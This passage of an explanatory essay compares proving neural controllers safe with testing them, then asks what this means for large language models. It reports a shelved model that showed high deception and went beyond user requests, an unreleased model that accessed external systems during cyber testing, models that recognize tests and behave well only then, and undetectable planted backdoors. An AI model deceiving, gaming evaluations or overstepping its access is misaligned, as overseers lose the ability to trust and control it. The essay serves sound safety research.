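Testing a one-step condition can make a controller seem safer than it is. Suppose the designer wants the smallest weight w for which the example controller keeps every sampled state inside [−1, 1] for one step. This is a convex problem with one unknown, and 1,375 uniformly random states are enough to guarantee a one-step failure rate of at most 1%.

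In the worst case the guarantee allows, the sampled state farthest from zero is 0.99 away. The smallest weight that works there is about 0.19, which makes the next state 1.0101x. The condition fails only at the 1% of states more than 0.99 from zero. But the state grows by about 1% at every step, so every start except zero eventually leaves the interval. A start at 0.5 leaves on step 69.

A trajectory can reach the states where a certificate's condition fails, even if there are few of them. Testing whole trajectories avoids this problem, but the guarantee then covers only trajectories of the tested length.

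The second method in *Training with Hard Constraints* faces this problem. It trains a controller and a certificate in the ordinary way, then fixes everything except the certificate's last layer and chooses that layer's weights with the scenario approach. The conditions are linear in those weights, so the optimization is a linear program. If the earlier layers or the controller were also free, the optimization would no longer be convex and the bound would not apply.

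With a million samples, this took 94 seconds for a random system with ten state variables. The conditions hold on all but 0.013% of the region, with a one-in-a-billion chance that this bound is wrong. On a five-variable version, the same method took 31 seconds, while the paper's fully proved method took almost 32 hours. However, sampling may miss some states that violate the conditions, and the certificate guarantees that the system reaches its goal safely with a probability above 99.9% only if the conditions hold throughout the region.

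### An adversary chooses the worst case

A failure rate is an average over random trials, but an adversary who can choose the starting state needs only one that fails. In the example with w = 0.19, choosing x = 1 makes the controller fail at once, every time. More trials would shrink the set of bad states but would not show that it is empty. In a plant with many state variables, or with images as inputs, that set can be too small for random sampling to hit but still easy to find by following a gradient.

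For example, the full quadrotor from Li and colleagues' two-stage training converged in a million simulations. If their starting points were independent random draws and the controller was already fixed, the failure rate is below about one in 72,000, with β = one in a million. Gradient search still found violations, which do not show that the controller fails but do show how much a directed search can find that random trials miss.

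### Proof for the images, sampling for the starts

Some methods use proof where a guarantee on average is not enough, and sampling elsewhere. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this for vehicles that steer by camera. The vehicle's state might be its heading and its distance from the centre of the lane. The same state can produce many different images, depending on light, road surface and surroundings, and no equation describes them all.

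A trained neural network generates images from the state and ten additional numbers that represent the surroundings. For each sampled starting state, α,β-CROWN bounds every state that the vehicle can reach in K steps, whatever those ten numbers are and even if they change from step to step. If all these states lie within the lane, the starting state counts as verified.

Sampling then extends the result to new starts. If a share v of N random starts is verified, the probability that a new start is safe for K steps is, with confidence 1 − δ, at least

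v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

Ma and colleagues use N = 2,000. With δ = 10⁻⁶, this formula guarantees only 94% even if every start is verified. The formula for a test without failures would give 99.3% from the same data, so their bound is unnecessarily loose for controllers that do very well.

The method verifies individual starting states, so it does not have to divide the whole state region into boxes, and the number of starting states does not depend on the size of the controller. Training begins with a controller that imitates a standard one and includes the verifier's bounds in the loss. It focuses on starting states that are hard to verify and gradually increases K.

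They tested it on a simulated taxiing aircraft, a simulated car and a real car at one-tenth scale. They trained an image generator for each simulator on 20,000 images, then used 400 more to adapt the car's generator to the real track. The method's guaranteed probabilities were considerably higher than those of three other training methods, and its controllers followed their lanes about as well.

The guarantee protects against an adversary who controls the lighting but not one who chooses the starting state. It also assumes that every image the camera could record is within a fixed distance of one that the generator can produce. No finite set of images can establish this, and Ma and colleagues do not report this distance for their generators. The images are only 8 by 16 pixels, in greyscale.

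## What does the gap imply for assuring large models?

The controllers that researchers have synthesized with proofs have at most a few hundred neurons, and their safety conditions fit on one line. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody has written down its safety condition. The gap between verification and synthesis therefore does not carry over directly to large models, and it matters for them only to the extent that proofs about them are possible at all.

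### Larger networks on several processors

Memory is one obstacle, because bound propagation keeps a network's weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds on a graphics processor, and for a large network these do not fit. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts to verification two techniques for training large models on many processors at once.

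Tensor parallelism splits both the weights and the calculation across processors. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and about a billion weights, two processors needed 13.5 GB each, compared with 26.8 GB on a single processor. But the experiment measured memory, not how many properties the verifier could prove, and a network with one hidden layer is the easiest kind to bound.

On deeper networks the method loses precision. Exact bounds for the hidden neurons would require constant communication between processors, so the program uses interval arithmetic for some of them. On classifiers of handwritten digits with 256 neurons per layer, the bounds differed from the single-processor ones by at most this much:

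| Layers | Largest difference in a bound |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00000006 |
| 4 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 792 |

The bounds stay sound, but one that is off by hundreds is almost certainly useless.

The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the storage. Each processor holds a piece of every weight matrix and assembles the full matrix just before using it. This left the bounds identical to the last bit and cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks. It saved no memory in branch and bound, where the adjustable slopes α take up most of it. For the six-layer digit classifier, the weights occupy 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB.

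Vorobyov and Ilyushin also ran the sharded verifier on a 75,000-parameter transformer, the architecture behind large language models, and on an image classifier with about 95 MB of weights. It proved a property of the classifier without any case splits. All their experiments used two processors, and the properties concerned small changes to a single input. More hardware will make it possible to verify larger models, but it won't by itself enlarge the input regions that a proof can cover.

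### A language model, one layer at a time

Researchers often study a language model through a stand-in, a second network that imitates one layer while activating only a few neurons for any text. Each neuron in the stand-in, called a feature, gets a readable label based on the texts that activate it. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) used a verifier to bound how far a stand-in can differ from the layer it imitates.

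Ordinary tests of stand-ins are not enough. In one example, the strongest features for a request concern cultivating a pathogen, so an auditor who reads them would block it. After a paraphrase with the same meaning, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through. Across nine pairs of model and stand-in, the 20 strongest features before and after one word was replaced with a synonym overlapped by only 27 to 70% at the layer with the least overlap.

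The proofs enclose a layer's activations for many paraphrases of a sentence in one region and bound the largest difference between the layer and its stand-in over that region. At the first layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the typical bound for one kind of stand-in was below 1. That is not small, since paraphrasing changes the model's own activations by about as much. The bounds grew in later layers, and the verifier's looseness does not explain this, because the differences that attacks actually found grew too.

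Retraining one stand-in against the verifier's bounds, as in certified training, cut the proved difference by about 90%. Even then, the verifier could guarantee only two or three of the 20 strongest features under paraphrase. Part of the problem is that GPT-2 itself changes its prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) for 21% of the paraphrases that replace a single word.

These proofs apply to a real language model, but each covers only one layer. Each layer's region comes from sampled activations, so it may omit some that permitted texts could cause. To cover the whole model, Ladner and Althoff propose choosing one box of activations per layer and proving that each layer maps its box into the next one. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes they can currently handle are about five times too small. Among other remedies, they suggest retraining the language model to tighten its bounds,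 which is a form of synthesis.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the model

A verifier that ignores how a network works has to treat every region of inputs as a new problem. An explanation of the network's method could shorten the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024) tested this idea on tiny transformers that have to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 of these models and wrote 102 proof strategies.

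There are about 17 million possible inputs, so running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy. The shorter proofs rely on what the researchers found inside the models. The attention mechanism gives each number a weight that grows about 3.4-fold whenever the number rises by one, and then the model copies the numbers with the most weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can therefore check only sequences with at most three different numbers and assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out:

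| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one trick for tightening the bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first and gives up less than five percentage points. Its advantage also grows with the length of the input, because each additional number multiplies the work for the first proof by more than 64, while the work for the second grows only with the square of the length.

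The explanation has to be faithful for this to work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general scheme as a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance, so a poor explanation gives a weak bound or a long proof. The main obstacle Gross and colleagues found was what they call structureless error, parts of the network that look like noise. In practice these errors mostly cancel out, but a proof has to assume they all add up in the worst way.

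*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how quickly this goes wrong in a deep model. A crosscoder is a stand-in that describes many layers with one shared set of features, and it could in principle replace the explanation that researchers had to write by hand for each model. Let ε be the error bound after one layer, K the most that the next layer can stretch a difference, and t the new error that this layer adds. The bound then becomes

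K·ε + t

With K = 2 and t = 0.01 at every layer, the bound is 0.01 after one layer, 41 after 12 and about 168,000 after 24. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the paper gets meaningful bounds within a single layer but none for the whole model.

Training for provability also helped here. Much of the error comes from features that act on the same neuron. When the crosscoder's training penalized this overlap, the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input rose from 30% to 80%, while the reconstruction error rose by 20%. As with Ladner and Althoff's stand-ins, the training changed only the explanation, not the language model.

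### What would the proof have to state?

In every problem so far, the requirement could be written as a formula. ACAS Xu must not report "clear of conflict" in certain situations, and arithmetic determines which of four numbers is largest. Some statements about a language model can also be written as formulas, such as "the predicted token stays the same when a synonym replaces this word", but no formula states that a model is harmless over all texts.

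Whether a text is harmful depends on who reads it and what they do next. The same facts about overdoses can help a nurse and endanger someone else. In control terms, the reader and the rest of the world are the plant, and no equation describes how they respond.

One substitute is to train a second network to score texts for harm and require a low score for everything the model writes. A proof would then establish only that the scores are low. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 texts of 1,000 tokens, and the scoring network will be wrong on some of them. A search for a model whose texts all score low could settle on one that writes harmful texts the network wrongly scores as low, just as a search for a barrier function can settle on one that certifies only a single state.

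Requirements on actions can be much easier to state. For example, "never open a network connection" is precise. Enforcing it hardly requires a proof about billions of weights, because software outside the model can block the connection, as a shield does for a controller. Cases where the permitted action is itself the problem, such as giving a misleading answer, are harder.

### How developers decide on a release

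Instead of proving models safe, developers train them toward the behaviour they want, for example by rewarding answers that human or automated raters prefer, and then test them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the safeguards by stage. During research, OpenAI confines models to sandboxes, computing environments cut off from other systems. For internal use, it tests alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and monitors behaviour closely. For public release, it adds protections against misuse and misalignment at scale.

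OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the tests: fixed sets of questions, monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

Such tests decided whether a model was released in autumn 2026. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what users had asked without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour.

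This resembles the second clause of the synthesis problem, which requires a controller to be good at its job as well as safe. Persistence makes an agent useful but also more likely to push past a limit. However, the decision was based on a judgment that the test results fell short of a company standard, and no theorem connects that standard to what the model would have done after release.

Tests can also end without an answer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August, after internal evaluations, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. The company expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. A verifier that returns "unknown" leaves an engineer similarly unsure, though it can at least keep running toward a definite answer.

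### The case for checking the finished model

Checking one candidate takes less computation than searching for a safe one. For controllers, worst-case theorems and measurements, such as those on the nine Cersyve tasks, support this claim. It holds more loosely for large models, where running a test suite takes far less computation than training the model but establishes far less than a proof would.

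Outsiders can also check a model. Anyone can verify a proof certificate by running the checker, without trusting its author, and testing the model on random prompts requires only access to it. Evidence about training is harder for outsiders to use because it depends on the developer's records.

The number of trials needed does not grow with the model either, so 1,375 trials without a failure still bound the failure rate at 1%. This bound is a theorem, but it holds only if the trials resemble real use. OpenAI's account of its measurements has a heading on external validity and "eval-awareness", a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Suppose a model fails on 5% of real requests but recognizes 99.9% of test prompts and behaves perfectly on those. It would pass all 1,375 trials about 93% of the time. Small controllers, such as thermostats, do not have this problem because they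 cannot recognize a test.

The scale of use also matters, because a system that answers a billion requests a day and fails on one in a million fails a thousand times a day. Showing that the failure rate is even that low would take about 14 million trials without a failure, and someone or something would have to judge each trial correctly.

### The case for assurance during training

An arbitrary trained network may be infeasible to check. Verification is coNP-complete in the worst case, and even small networks were often too hard to check when they had not been trained with verification in mind. Wurm recounts a result by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network can contain planted behaviour that no efficient test can detect.

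Training can make a network easier to check. The evidence for this is strong for controllers and image classifiers, though the classifiers lost a good deal of accuracy. The stand-ins for GPT-2 extend the evidence to small parts of language models, but nobody has shown it for a whole large model. A developer also needs a formal specification to train against, and the lack of one is as much of a problem for training as for verification.

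Rejecting a model that fails a test does not produce a safe one. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra kept one model from the public, but to get a better one, the developer has to return to the search, using what the test revealed, and then run a fresh test.

Another reason to start early is that a capable language model can cause harm before anyone releases it, whereas a drone controller in a simulator can't crash into anything. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. The company then tightened its sandboxing and network access, and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

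OpenAI's rules already made this distinction. The company's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability. For a model with "Critical" capability, it also requires them during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it confirmed the Astra decision, goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI acknowledges that matching that rigour for AI models is difficult.

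Such documentation is training-time assurance in an organizational sense. It can record what the developer monitored and how they contained the model, but unlike certified training, it does not bound what the finished model will do. In practice, training-time assurance also overlaps with testing, since much of the evidence in a training-time safety case would come from testing intermediate versions of the model.

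The arguments on both sides rest on different kinds of support once they reach large models:

| Claim | Small networks | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Checking can take exponential time | theorem, for worst-case networks | theorem for the worst case, silent about any particular model |
| Searching for safe weights is one level harder than checking | theorem, when most weights are fixed | analogy |
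| Finding a certificate takes many times as long as checking it | measurement on nine tasks | analogy |
| Training can make a network easier to check | measurement | measurement for stand-ins of single layers, analogy for whole models |
| The number of trials does not depend on size | theorem | theorem, if the trials match real use |
| Safeguards are needed before training ends | rarely relevant | reported incident |

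The second row needs the most caution. The complexity theorem concerns networks with specially chosen fixed weights and a precise condition, and large models have neither. It therefore doesn't show that making a large model safe is harder than testing whether it is safe. That could still be true, but the evidence would have to come from experience with training and testing.

### Letting the model write the proof

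A third approach is to have the large model write a small controller or program together with a proof that it is safe, and to check the proof with a short, trusted program. This requires no proof about the large model itself. For the example controller, the model might return w = 0.5 and the certificate V(x) = |x|. Checking these takes a few lines of arithmetic, and the check is valid even if the model makes errors or is deceptive.

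*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) develops this idea with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. The system could be a neural network, but a program that an AI writes for the purpose is much easier to verify.

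Critics mostly object to the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Dickson also argues that, for the most serious threats, nobody can model the biology or social behaviour in enough detail or measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Supporters can reply that engineers already rely on imperfect models of bridges and aircraft, and that many useful tasks are narrower than "prevent all harm".

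The record on small controllers partly supports both sides. Proofs about simplified plants have been useful, and the checkers rarely made mistakes. But some correct proofs did not establish what people wanted, as with ACAS Xu and the control envelopes that ignored small errors. If this happens with two to six state variables, it will happen more often with a world model that covers a hospital or a power grid.

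In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked them to write programs with proofs that the programs met the specifications. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an SMT solver, while Lean generally requires the author to spell out more of it.

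The same work allows a rough comparison with verification. On an older set of Dafny problems, where the program is given and only the proof hints are missing, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year, compared with 82% for writing a program together with its proof. Proving a given program was thus easier, though the two sets of problems were different and the 2025 models are now well behind current ones. The gap is also much smaller than the complexity classes might suggest, probably because people write specifications for programs they expect to exist.

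Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024, *Global Lyapunov functions*) trained a transformer to propose Lyapunov functions. Finding a Lyapunov function for a given system is hard, so they produced training examples by the easier route of picking a function and then constructing a system that it certifies. The trained model outperformed existing solvers on polynomial systems and also found functions for some non-polynomial systems. An incorrect proposal wastes only the time needed to reject it. The systems had no controller left to design, so the model searched only for a certificate, not for a controller and certificate together.

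By 2026, AI models were also helping with theory, such as the hardness proof for static output feedback. Ladner and Althoff used AI to translate their proofs into Lean, where a computer checked every step.

Better AI search can narrow the practical gap without changing the worst case. An AI model that runs in polynomial time is a polynomial-time algorithm, so the hardness results apply to it too. Some safe networks may also have no short safety proof for it to find. If every safe ReLU network had one of polynomial length, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers consider unlikely. But a model that designs a controller does not have to prove an arbitrary one safe. It can discard a network it cannot prove safe and design a simpler controller, as human engineers do when they choose a linear controller with a quadratic certificate.

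AI also helps build verifiers, such as Vibecheck, so verification and synthesis may both get faster while the ratio of their speeds stays about the same. None of these results measures that ratio for controllers.

The approach works best where a small program can do the job. A large model can write a cruise controller with a proof, and the car can then run without the model. But the model cannot write a small program that answers medical questions as well as it does, so such tasks still require the large model, and its developers still depend on training and tests.
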